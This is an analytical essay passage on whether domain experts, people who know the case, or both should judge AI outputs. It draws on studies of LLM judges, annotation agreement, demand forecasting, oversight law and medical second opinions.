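Kempermann and colleagues tried to measure how much a judge misses without facts about the user. They had AI models turn about 2,700 Reddit posts into plain questions on eight themes in health and personal finance, and two researchers kept six questions per theme. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions with no information about who was asking. Professionals with experience in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts such as income, health and family situation. OpenAI's o3 model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each client.

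| Who the answer was for | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| A generic user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| A client with low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| A client with medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| A client with high vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

The ranges cover the average scores of the three AI systems. One of the clients in the bottom row is a 17-year-old girl who has just regained a healthy weight after anorexia. She asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommends eating fewer calories than one burns, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. It ends by advising anyone with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional. The recommendations are sensible for many adults, but they could trigger a relapse in this girl. A dietitian who read the answer without her profile would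 have little reason to mark it down.

Kempermann and colleagues' other worked example is less convincing. The client is a delivery driver who earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and has come into a small inheritance. They object that the AI system suggested a savings account, which would earn less than the debt costs him. But in the answer they print, the system suggests the account only as a place to keep the money while he decides. It then recommends paying off high-interest debt such as credit cards, which is good advice for him.

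The size of the drop is also doubtful. Nobody validated o3's scores against human ratings, and the clients were hypothetical. When o3 scored an answer for a particular client, its instructions allowed it to take off a point if the client was highly vulnerable and add one if the client had strong resources. That could account for half of the two-point drop. The top marks for safeguards went to advice tailored to the client, which a system that knew nothing about the client could hardly give. Still, the example of the girl shows that a profile can reveal a real danger.

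A second experiment tested whether the problem goes away when users describe their situation in the question. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts using two rankings for each theme. Ten professionals ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of AI systems ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

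For the most vulnerable clients, including the five facts that professionals ranked highest narrowed the gap between the two scores from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from a little over 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health. Neither way of choosing the facts closed the gap, and the choice between them made no significant difference. The two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts in health and 3.75 in finance. The remaining gap is again hard to interpret, because it is not much larger than the one point that o3's instructions allowed it to deduct for vulnerability.

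This is better evidence for the value of context than for the value of the people who have it. The judge that spotted the danger to the girl had never met her and had only read 14 facts about her, so a dietitian with the same profile might have done at least as well. The girl knows her own history better than anyone, yet she might still have liked the diet plan. But someone has to know which facts belong in a profile. The professionals agreed closely about this for debt (0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1) and hardly at all for drinking, gambling and other risky habits (0.15).

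### What writers meant and what readers saw

A more direct comparison would ask someone who knows the case for an answer and then check whether strangers give the same one. Studies of emotion and sarcasm do this with people's own writing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six strangers then labelled each post, three who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these.

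Li and colleagues compared the labels by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. Strangers who resembled the author scored slightly higher (0.32) than other strangers (0.28), and five language models scored higher still, averaging 0.40. The models' guesses were right about as often as the human strangers' (38% of the time), but the models found half of the emotions that authors reported, while the strangers who resembled the author found 29%.

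Readers who don't know the situation behind a remark may be unable to tell that it is sarcastic. One Twitter user thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. In fact, the writer had accused the user of lying about having a flight to catch straight afterwards. The tweet is one of 777 sarcastic tweets in the *iSarcasm* dataset (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), all labelled by the people who wrote them. On the part of the dataset that strangers also labelled, the majority verdict of three strangers scored 0.616 against the original labels. Automatic sarcasm detectors that had scored up to 0.874 on earlier datasets scored at most 0.364 on this one. The labels in those earlier datasets came from hashtags or strangers, so the higher scores may partly reflect an ability to match such labels rather than to detect sarcasm. In customer service, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025)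 found similarly low agreement between the emotions that participants reported and the ones outsiders saw (α = 0.21).

All of these studies treat the author's label as the truth, which is reasonable for what someone meant, but authors can be careless too. Li and colleagues had participants choose from 28 overlapping options for posts up to a year old, and didn't report whether participants would have made the same choices twice. Oprea and Magdy asked authors to explain each sarcastic tweet and had a linguist discard tweets whose explanations were unclear or unjustified. Writing a post also differs from judging an AI system's reply to it, because that judgment depends only partly on the writer's own feelings.

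Research on search engines comes closer, because it is about whether a result is useful to the person who searched. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared experts who had set the search topics themselves, experts who hadn't, and people who were neither experts nor topic setters. Comparing the two expert groups comes close to isolating the effect of knowing what a search was for. Agreement between the groups was low, which led to small but consistent differences in how the search systems scored. People who set a topic can also be wrong about it. When they reconsidered documents that they had rejected and outsiders had accepted, they changed their minds about almost half.

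Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, explain why hiring more strangers to rate search results may not help. If someone types a company's name to reach its website, raters who don't realise this will all make the same mistake. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, the researchers compared judges' ratings with searchers' own careful verdicts. Crowd workers with little training matched the verdicts worst, closely monitored professional raters did better, and a language model did best. However, the researchers had chosen the model and its instructions because they reproduced a sample of searchers' verdicts. So searchers don't have to judge every result, but someone has to collect enough of their verdicts to find out which substitute to trust.

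### Whose preference counts

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that when people rate AI answers for training, much of their disagreement reflects real differences between them, which averaging hides. The previous section, by contrast, treated disagreement among experts largely as noise that a developer can average out. A novice may want a long explanation that an engineer finds tiresome, and a compromise may suit neither.

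*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives an idea of how much individuals differ. Three people labelled each AI output for helpfulness or harmlessness. Where at least two of them agreed, the majority label matched an individual's own label 77% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The average could not have been below 67%, because at least two of the three labels on each of these items match the majority. The figures imply that all three people agreed on only 30–40% of these items.

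An AI model then predicted each person's labels from one to eight examples of that person's judgments. It was right 53% of the time for helpfulness and 49% for harmlessness. For harmlessness, always guessing the person's most common label would have been slightly more accurate (50%). A handful of past choices gives little information about what someone wants, at least to the models in this study.

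People also struggle to judge on someone else's behalf. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read each of 175 pairs of conversations and said which one the user would find more satisfying, or that they were about the same. They agreed 47% of the time, only slightly more than chance (κ = 0.19). In a small study, *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators who judged on behalf of a described user agreed on 94% of ordinary prompts, but the results for prompts tailored to the user were too noisy to interpret. The tailored prompts required annotators to keep track of more constraints and to take the side of someone whose tastes they might not share. Both percentages measure how often annotators agreed with each other, not how accurately they judged what the user would prefer.

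### Forecasters who know the product

Business forecasting has a firmer reference standard, because forecasts can later be compared with the actual figures. In the 1992 experiment by Sanders and Ritzman, the practitioners had no technical knowledge of forecasting, while the students had one of two levels of it. Technical knowledge had little value, and the practitioners' lead depended on how variable the data were. Everyone's forecasts were worse for more variable series, but the practitioners' held up better than the alternatives, which included statistical methods. A likely reason is that a sudden jump in sales looks like noise to a student, while someone at the company may remember the promotion that caused it.

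Students are weak stand-ins for experts, however, because they had learned techniques but hadn't spent years using them. A professional forecaster from outside the company would have been much harder to beat. A 1988 study by Edmundson, Lawrence and O'Connor helps to separate product knowledge from general experience. According to a review in Kerkkänen and Huiskonen's *The role of contextual information in demand forecasting* (2014), the study tested technical knowledge, forecasting experience and familiarity with the specific product separately, and familiarity with the product improved accuracy most.

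Researchers later studied how to combine such knowledge with a statistical forecast, a problem much like deciding what someone who knows the context should do with an AI system's draft. Sanders and Ritzman's follow-up, *Bringing judgment into combination forecasts* (1995), found that a combination of practitioners' forecasts and statistical ones was more accurate than either alone. The practitioners' judgment deserved more weight when sales varied a lot and less when they were stable.

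Managers often adjust the statistical forecast instead of averaging it with their own. This works best when they have a "broken-leg cue", psychologists' term for an unusual fact that a formula leaves out. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction. Consistent with this idea, the studies in Kerkkänen and Huiskonen's review found that large adjustments improved accuracy more than small ones, and that information about causes helped when it was highly reliable. Downward adjustments also worked better than upward ones, perhaps because managers' hopes for a product influence the upward ones.

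Without such a cue, familiarity with the business can make forecasts worse. The in-house forecasts of 13 large Australian manufacturers were not consistently more accurate than a simple rule that projects past sales forward. The forecasters were biased and repeated their errors, which seemed to cancel out any benefit from their inside knowledge. Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock, in *Judgmental Forecasting*, describe an experiment in which people changed reliable statistical forecasts and ignored the forecasts when they would have been a good starting point. Incentives can add to the problem, since some forecasters aim low so that sales will beat the target.

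Context can also explain events without helping anyone predict them. After seeing the figures, managers at an international manufacturer could often say why demand had suddenly changed, for example because a customer had switched to a cheaper product. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen, who studied the company, calculate that in some situations even apparently valuable information cannot improve a forecast.

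If the same pattern holds for AI drafts, corrections from someone who knows the case deserve the most trust when they are based on a specific fact the system lacked. For example, a family doctor might remove a statin from the draft because she knows the patient has refused it. If she lowers a dose because it feels a little high for this patient, the forecasting studies give much less reason to prefer her judgment to the draft.

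## The case for dividing the judgment between them

A third view of who should judge AI work is that the family doctor and the pharmacologist should each answer only the questions they can answer, and neither should give an overall verdict. If the doctor's corrections deserve the most trust when they rest on facts about her patient, it may be a mistake to ask her about anything else.

For the 80-year-old woman, the pharmacologist would say whether the four heart drugs are safe together for someone with weak kidneys. The family doctor would say why the woman stopped taking them and whether that reason still holds. Neither would score the whole plan out of ten, because the pharmacologist would have to assume something about the woman's wishes, and the score wouldn't show that assumption. Separate answers also help anyone improving the AI system, because poor pharmacology and missing facts about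 the patient need different fixes.

### What a second judge adds

The simple model shows how much an organisation could gain by using both people. In the earlier example with *g* = 0.5, *r* = 0.25 and no handover, the expert's overall ratings correlated with true quality at 0.71, and the context holder's at 0.79.

Suppose someone adds the two overall ratings. The expert contributes all of the soundness. The context holder contributes all of the fit, plus the quarter of the soundness that she can read, which has a variance of 0.125. The total therefore equals true quality plus a second count of that quarter. Its covariance with true quality is 1 + 0.125 = 1.125, and its variance is 1 + 0.125 + 2 × 0.125 = 1.375, so the correlation is 1.125/√1.375, or 0.96. If the context holder rates only the fit, no soundness is counted twice and the total equals true quality.

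| What the organisation uses | Correlation with true quality | Chance of picking the better of two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall rating | 0.71 | 75% |
| Context holder's overall rating | 0.79 | 79% |
| Sum of the two overall ratings | 0.96 | 91% |
| Expert's score for soundness plus context holder's score for fit | 1.00 | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from having both people, and asking them separate questions adds only a little more. A second expert who judged soundness exactly as the first did would add nothing. The sum of the two overall ratings is also robust to overlap in what the judges can see. If *s* is the variance of everything that both can see, the correlation is (1 + *s*)/√(1 + 3*s*), which never falls below 0.94. On these assumptions, an organisation that already consults both people has little reason to redesign its forms.

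But in the model, judges leave out whatever they can't see, and real judges may guess. If each judge fills the gap with a confident guess that varies as much as the truth but is unrelated to it, the expert's correlation falls to 0.50 and the context holder's to 0.63. The sum of their ratings reaches only 0.75. Separate scores still reach 1.0, because nobody has to guess. So the case for separate questions depends on how often people rate things they can't assess. The lay participants found inaccurate medical answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers, which suggests that this happens often.

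Someone must still decide how much weight each score gets, but a rough choice is usually good enough. If an organisation puts both scores on the same scale and weights them equally, the combined score still has a 0.98 correlation with overall quality when soundness accounts for 70% of the variation in quality. When soundness accounts for 90%, the correlation drops to 0.89, and the expert's score alone would do better (0.95).

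### Who writes which criteria

Dividing the work requires knowing which questions each person answers well. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had previously been helped by a dietitian or a tutor to write criteria for judging AI answers. Each person worked on three requests in nutrition or algebra. One request, for example, came from a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease who wanted dietary advice. Participants wrote criteria after reading the request alone, then revised them after reading three AI answers. Five language models did the same.

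The experts wrote criteria that drew on facts outside the request. One dietitian required any recommended breakfast cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay people asked for what they would want as readers, such as a full list of ingredients, a clear layout or foods within their budget. The language models mostly turned the request into a checklist. Their criteria sometimes contradicted the experts', for instance by requiring an explanation involving the glycaemic index when a dietitian wanted the answer to avoid the term.

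Two details complicate this division. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each that required the AI system to ask follow-up questions, while the lay people and the language models wrote none. The dietitians knew that good advice depends on someone's eating history and preferences, so part of their expertise was knowing which facts about the case they lacked. The dietitians also paid attention to clarity. After reading the answers, they wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about whether the text was understandable, compared with 1.8 for the lay people.

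Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged workflow. Experts write criteria before they see any output, so that a fluent answer doesn't lower their standards. Language models add basic checks that the answer covers the request, and help make vague criteria precise. Lay users comment on clarity and presentation during the usability tests that developers run anyway. If there is money left, the experts then check the outputs for errors and omissions.

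The researchers have not tried this workflow or tested whether the criteria make scores more reliable. The lay people were also not context holders in the full sense, because none of them was the woman with Crohn's disease, so nobody in the study could say whether the advice suited her. The results support having experts write criteria about facts and safety, but provide little evidence about what a real user would add.

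### What happened when a team tried to involve experts

A careful plan can fail because expert time is expensive. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One researcher joined the team, attended its meetings and interviewed the developers and the teaching consultants who advised them.

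The team first hoped to record real consultations between consultants and lecturers, which would have been full of case context, but recording might have discouraged lecturers from talking openly. Instead, the team had 18 consultants type advice to a simulated lecturer, which produced just over 130 conversations. The consultants found the work repetitive, and one said two or three conversations at a time were the limit. The conversations were too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them.

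To evaluate the chatbot, the developers drafted criteria from published advice on good teaching consultations and refined them in three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. Some experts struggled to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. The team then asked experts to score the chatbot's answers against the finished criteria. The experts had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason, which soon proved too tedious. The developers took over the scoring, on the grounds that they had learned from the workshops how the experts thought. They also used a language model as a judge, although its scores could change when they altered its instructions.

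By the end, the experts had shaped the questions, but other people and a model were answering them. The lecturers meant to use the chatbot had no part in the scoring that Szymanski and colleagues describe. The study covers one small team and did not measure whether its scores were accurate. It still suggests that having two people judge every output may be hard to keep up, and that organisations may need to save the second judge for outputs where a mistake would be serious.

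### Specialists who can only rule things out

Judgment can also be divided among experts. For problems as specialised as those in *TheoPhysEval*, there may be no single expert who can give the right answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, build on the observation that a narrow specialist can often still rule out an answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is making a patient ill but may be sure it isn't heart disease.

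Their method uses such statements to estimate how often an AI system is right, without anyone knowing the right answers. It applies to multiple-choice questions with *K* options, one of which is correct. For each question, a specialist rules out one wrong option, and every wrong option must be equally likely to be ruled out. The evaluator then counts "hits", the questions on which the AI system chose the option the specialist ruled out.

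The estimate follows in three steps:

- If the AI system is right, it cannot have chosen the ruled-out option.
- If it is wrong, it chose one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and there is a 1 in *K* − 1 chance that this is the ruled-out one.
- The hit rate is therefore (1 − accuracy)/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × hit rate.

Suppose an AI system answers 500 questions with four options each and scores 60 hits. The hit rate is 0.12, so its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.12 = 0.64.

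An estimate based on ruled-out options is less precise than one based on right answers. Its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth, is 3 × √(0.12 × 0.88/500), or 0.044. With the right answers to all 500 questions, it would be √(0.64 × 0.36/500), or 0.021, about half as large. An evaluator would need about 2,060 ruled-out options to match the precision of 500 right answers. This gap grows quickly with the number of options per question. With 16 options and an AI system that is right a fifth of the time, it takes about 70 ruled-out options to match the precision of each right answer.

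The requirement that wrong options be equally likely is easy to break. If specialists choose which option to rule out, they will probably pick an obviously bad one, which the AI system would also avoid. Hits might then fall from 60 to 30, and the estimated accuracy would rise to 0.82 even though the AI system had not improved. Yin and colleagues prevent this by assigning one specialist to each option. For each question, they would pick a specialist at random and ask whether the option in that person's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one option at random.

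The method also assumes that the specialists are right. If each of them failed to recognise one in ten cases from their own field, and these mistakes were unrelated to the AI system's, the estimate in the example would drop from 0.64 to about 0.59, and collecting more answers would not correct it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap. They point to existing methods for some of these problems but did not test them here.

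Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from answer keys, without specialists, so their experiments test the statistics and not whether real experts can do the task. On questions from American medical licensing exams, samples of 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On a test with ten options per question, the average was within a point of the answer key's 78%, but the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of 12 points. When the task was to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, estimates from a small set were too unstable to be useful. Combining ruled-out options with some right answers, and giving more weight to whichever was more precise, generally reduced the error.

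Yin and colleagues also used the hit rate to guide two programs that search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on all three tests. The researchers tried maximising both the raw rate of avoiding ruled-out options and the corrected accuracy estimate, and reported whichever worked better, which somewhat inflates the results. Both scores rank any set of candidates in the same order, yet on the hardest test one program reached 47.2% with the raw rate and 42.4% with the corrected estimate, so chance may have had a large effect on the search.

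People who know the case can rule things out too. A patient may not know which of four tablets is best for her heart, but know that one made her faint. In software, as Yin and colleagues point out, engineers who don't know what is causing a fault can often confirm that it isn't in the part they look after. Such statements can help reject a particular draft or narrow a search. They would not work in the formula unless someone chose at random which option to ask about, and much AI work has no list of options with a single right answer.

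### What the law asks of overseers

European law has rules about who may oversee AI systems, but they don't specify whether overseers need domain expertise or knowledge of the case. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence could include knowing the person a decision affects, but the article doesn't mention this. The National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

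For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, *Article 14* requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for police and border authorities. Both people answer the same question, so this does not divide the judgment between them.

Data protection law comes closer to the third view. People in the EU can ask for human intervention when a fully automated decision has a serious effect on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, quotes European guidance that the person reviewing the decision must have the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. A loan applicant can therefore explain that a missed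 payment was the bank's mistake, and the reviewer must take that into account, but the applicant has no share in the final decision. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that nobody has fully defined what makes such intervention meaningful.

An example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shows why experts and people who know the case both need authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set pupils' grades, partly from their schools' past results. About 40% of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The teachers knew the pupils, and the Royal Statistical Society offered statistical expertise, but Ofqual engaged little with the society, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change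 how the algorithm was used. The pupils never sat the exams, so no one can check whether the teachers or the algorithm predicted better. But even perfect judgments from the teachers and the statisticians would have had little effect without the power to act on them.

### When the two answers conflict

Suppose the pharmacologist finds a plan sound and the family doctor says the patient doesn't want it. They don't really disagree, because they answered different questions, but someone still has to decide what to do. Adding their scores works for ranking drafts but works poorly for approving them, since a plan that would poison the patient is unacceptable even if she likes it. An organisation could instead let either person reject a draft, but they would then wrongly reject more good drafts between them. If each wrongly rejects one good draft in ten, independently of the other, together they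 reject 19% of good drafts.

Dividing the questions can also make it unclear who is to blame. If the patient comes to harm, the pharmacologist can say that she only checked the drugs, and the doctor can say that he left the drugs to her. The EDPS warns that when people and machines share a decision without clear roles, it can cause confusion and reduce accountability. That warning concerns a human working with a machine, but two humans could easily have the same problem. One solution is to give the final decision to one of them, who must read the other's answer and record a reason for overruling it. This partly brings back the question of who should judge, though whoever decides would at least know what the other found.

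The hardest faults to catch are those that can be seen only by combining general knowledge with knowledge of the case. Imagine an AI system recommends the usual dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient's daughter knows that her mother takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy, for low mood, but has no reason to think this matters. She confirms that her mother is happy to take the new tablets. The pharmacologist knows that St John's wort weakens warfarin, but she approves the dose because the record doesn't mention the remedy. The plan is dangerous even though both women answered their own questions correctly.

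In the model, such faults form a third component of quality that neither separate score captures. If they account for a fifth of the variation, the best possible correlation for the combined scores falls from 1.0 to 0.89. If they account for half, it falls to 0.71, no better than the expert alone in the earlier example. More careful scoring can't recover the loss, because the daughter needs to pass on a fact that her score doesn't contain.

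A doctor who follows the same patients in and out of hospital may have both pieces of knowledge, but most AI outputs will not have a judge like that. Another solution, suggested by the dietitians' follow-up questions, is for the pharmacologist to ask what else the patient takes before she approves anything. A standard form could include that question, because the danger of herbal remedies is well known. For an interaction that nobody foresaw when writing the form, the pharmacologist and the person who knows the patient would probably have to talk to each other.

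## Evidence from medicine

Doctors already combine domain expertise with knowledge of the case when they make referrals. A family doctor who can't work out what is wrong with a patient sends her to a hospital, where doctors who have never met her form their own view. Researchers can then compare the two diagnoses. The doctors in these studies judged patients, not AI outputs, but many of the comparisons are between someone who knows the case and a doctor new to it.

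### Referrals and second opinions

In *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), Van Such and colleagues compared the referring and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care had sent to the Mayo Clinic, an academic medical centre in Minnesota. The final diagnosis matched the referring one in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and was distinctly different in 21%. Mayo Clinic announced the results as a measure of diagnostic error. James Naessens, who led the research, found it troubling that more than one in five referred patients might have arrived with a completely wrong diagnosis.

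On that reading, strangers at Mayo were much better judges than the clinicians who knew the patients. But the study could not have favoured the referring clinicians, because it used Mayo's diagnosis as the reference standard. Any disagreement counted against the referring clinician, even if Mayo was wrong. Suppose two doctors each diagnose 80% of patients correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Only one of them will be right in 32% of cases, so a researcher who treats the second doctor's answer as the truth will put the first doctor's accuracy at 68% or less.

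Doctors also tend to refer the patients they are unsure about. A family doctor might diagnose 1,000 patients, get 950 right and refer the 50 she is least sure of. If 25 of those 50 diagnoses are wrong, a study of her referrals would show an error rate of 50%, although her overall rate is 5%. The same study would miss her other 25 errors. Naessens worried about such errors too, because patients who aren't referred may never get the right diagnosis.

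The second doctor usually also has more information. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) studied 173 patients at a university hospital in Utrecht. Only 23–33% of the scans, endoscopies and pathology tests done for the second opinion repeated earlier ones. When the hospital reached a diagnosis, it typically took about two months, and an illness can become easier to recognise in that time.

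Mayo's doctors were generalists in its division of General Internal Medicine, with the support of a large hospital. The sample contained every referral from nurse practitioners and physician assistants and an equal number from doctors, who have considerably more training. Mayo found no significant differences between these groups. If a lack of expertise had caused most of the disagreement, the referring doctors' diagnoses should have held up better, unless doctors refer harder cases.

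Second opinions often compare one specialist with another, so they provide little evidence about the value of knowing the patient. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 120 people who came to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, with a diagnosis and a treatment plan from elsewhere. The centre changed 13 of the diagnoses in ways that led to a treatment with better expected results. Reviewers expected 42 patients to benefit and 2 to do worse, including those whose treatment changed but whose diagnosis did not. Many changes made treatment milder; 21 patients had less surgery or none, while 6 had more.

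The reviewers agreed almost perfectly about which treatment changes mattered (κ = 0.95), but they all worked at the centre whose advice they were assessing. They were told to predict each change's effect on a generic patient in the same situation, and they did not look at what happened to the actual patients. A plan that suited the typical patient therefore counted as an improvement even if the actual patient had good reasons to prefer the old one.

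Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues (2017), in *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, followed 485 patients in São Paulo whom spine surgeons had advised to have an operation. A rehabilitation doctor and a general orthopaedic surgeon both examined each patient without knowing the first surgeon's opinion, which avoided one source of bias. They then agreed on a diagnosis, which matched the first surgeon's in 53% of cases. Patients for whom surgery still seemed possible went on to a panel of senior spine surgeons. Of the 425 patients who completed the process, 143 were advised to have surgery, and only 66 of these were advised to have the operation the first surgeon had recommended.

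Two doctors who don't operate on spines changed spine surgeons' diagnoses in nearly half of all cases, which shows only that specialists often disagree about back pain. The Mayo announcement implies that every change corrected an error. That may be true, since surgeons might be too ready to see a problem that surgery can fix.

The rate of disagreement also varies greatly with the kind of patient. In Utrecht, the second opinion produced a new diagnosis for only 13% of patients. Most had arrived without a diagnosis, often complaining of tiredness or abdominal pain, and most left without one. Of the 26 who arrived with a diagnosis, 2 received a different one. Burger and colleagues note that Dutch second opinions come from doctors whose expertise is similar to the first doctor's, which may be why so few diagnoses changed. But with only 26 such patients, the true rate could be as high as Mayo's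 21%.

More studies of the same kind would not settle the question. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of second opinions that patients had sought themselves. None of the studies had a control group or kept the people assessing outcomes from knowing which patients had received a second opinion. In an Israeli survey, 91% of patients preferred the second opinion to the first, but patients who look for another doctor are often unhappy with the one they have. Among neurology patients, satisfaction returned to its earlier level within two years.

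### Familiar and unfamiliar doctors in hospital

A better comparison would follow patients to an outcome that neither doctor decides. Stevens and colleagues did this with 560,651 hospital admissions from 2013. The patients had Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, were 80 years old on average, and had one of the 20 most common medical diagnoses. Hospitalists, the patients' own primary care doctors or covering doctors treated them. These three groups correspond to three cells of the earlier two-by-two table, as the first two rows below show.

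| | Hospitalist | Patient's own doctor | Covering doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in hospital care | More | Less | Less |
| Knows the patient | No | Yes | No |
| Share of admissions | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Patients who died within 30 days | 10.8% | 8.6% | 11.0% |
| Odds of death, adjusted | 1 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Length of stay, adjusted | 1 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Specialist consultations, adjusted | 1 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
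| Patients discharged to their own home | 64.0% | 68.5% | 62.1% |
| Patients readmitted within 30 days | 23.0% | 23.0% | 24.3% |

The adjusted rows compare each group with hospitalists after allowing for recorded differences between patients and hospitals. Odds are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, so 0.94 means the odds of death were 6% lower.

Patients treated by their own doctors had the lowest death rate and were the most likely to go home instead of to a nursing home or rehabilitation hospital. They also stayed 12% longer than hospitalists' patients. Stevens and colleagues had expected familiarity to shorten stays and reduce the number of consultations, but the comparison with hospitalists contradicted both expectations. Patients treated by covering doctors had the highest death rate and the most readmissions.

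The survival advantage is smaller than the raw death rates suggest. If 10.8% of patients die under hospitalists, an odds ratio of 0.94 corresponds to 10.2%, or about 6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The raw gap was 22 per 1,000. The adjustment therefore removed almost three-quarters of the gap, which means that patients treated by their own doctors were generally at lower risk to begin with. For example, fewer of them had come from nursing homes (5.5% against 7.4%). Billing records don't show whether someone can walk or dress unaided, and an unrecorded difference in frailty could account for the remaining 6 deaths per 1,000.

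Further checks make this explanation less likely, without ruling it out. Patients treated by their own doctors had the lowest death rate at every level of illness that Stevens and colleagues examined, and the results were similar in hospitals where this arrangement was common and where it was rare. About three-quarters of the doctors who treated their own patients in hospital also covered for colleagues at some point in the year. The most informative check compared the same doctors in both roles, using those who had at least five patients in each. These doctors called in fewer specialists, sent more people home and had fewer deaths when treating their own patients than when covering.

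This comparison holds the doctor's training constant, so expertise cannot explain the difference, but differences between the patients might. A doctor can more easily look after her own patients when they are admitted on a quiet weekday than when they arrive by ambulance on a Saturday night, and the Saturday patients may be sicker in ways the records don't capture.

Even if familiarity does save lives, better judgment is only one possible reason. A patient may tell her own doctor things she wouldn't tell a stranger, or follow the doctor's advice more closely because she trusts them. The doctor may also visit more often. Good judgment can also shorten survival. If a family doctor knows that a dying patient doesn't want intensive care and respects her wish, the patient may die within 30 days instead of after 40, and her death will count against the doctor in the study.

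### Doctors with both kinds of knowledge

The table has no column for doctors who are experts in hospital care and also know the patient, but its figures allow a rough estimate of their effect. Hospitalists' patients had 8% lower odds of death than covering doctors' patients, and patients treated by their own doctors had 14% lower odds. If each kind of knowledge had the same proportional effect regardless of the other, a doctor with both would lower the odds by 21% compared with a covering doctor.

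David Meltzer, who heads hospital medicine at the University of Chicago, created a job that comes close to this description. He explained it in *In Conversation With… David Meltzer, MD, PhD* (2018), an interview on the American patient safety website PSNet. Each "Comprehensive Care Physician" looks after about 200 people at high risk of hospitalization. The doctor spends the morning on the wards and the afternoon in the clinic, and so treats the same patients in both places. Meltzer considers these doctors hospitalists because hospital patients take up at least half of their time.

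He tested the arrangement in a randomised trial, which avoids the main weakness of Stevens and colleagues' study. According to *Effects of comprehensive care physicians on patient experience outcomes and hospitalization*, the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Medicare patients to one of these doctors or to standard care, in which a primary care doctor sees patients in the clinic and hospitalists treat them on the ward. All had been in hospital in the past year or were in the emergency department when they joined. Flores, Schram and colleagues, in *Effects of a Comprehensive Care Physician Program on Hospitalization Rates*, analysed insurance claims for 1,916 of them. Patients with a Comprehensive Care Physician went into hospital 14% less often, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

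Patients' reports showed a larger reduction, of 22% after three months and at least 15% for the rest of the first year. However, 95% of the Comprehensive Care group were still answering the survey after a year, compared with 85% of the standard group, so the claims are more reliable. Patients in the Comprehensive Care group rated their doctors more highly and reported slightly better mental health (by 0.11 points on a five-point scale), but their general health was no different. In the interview, Meltzer said the team had not measured medical errors, which would have been closer to a test of judgment.

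The effect on patients who used the programme may be larger than 14%. The University of Chicago's *Comprehensive Care Community and Culture Study* reports that about 30% of enrolled patients did not engage with it.

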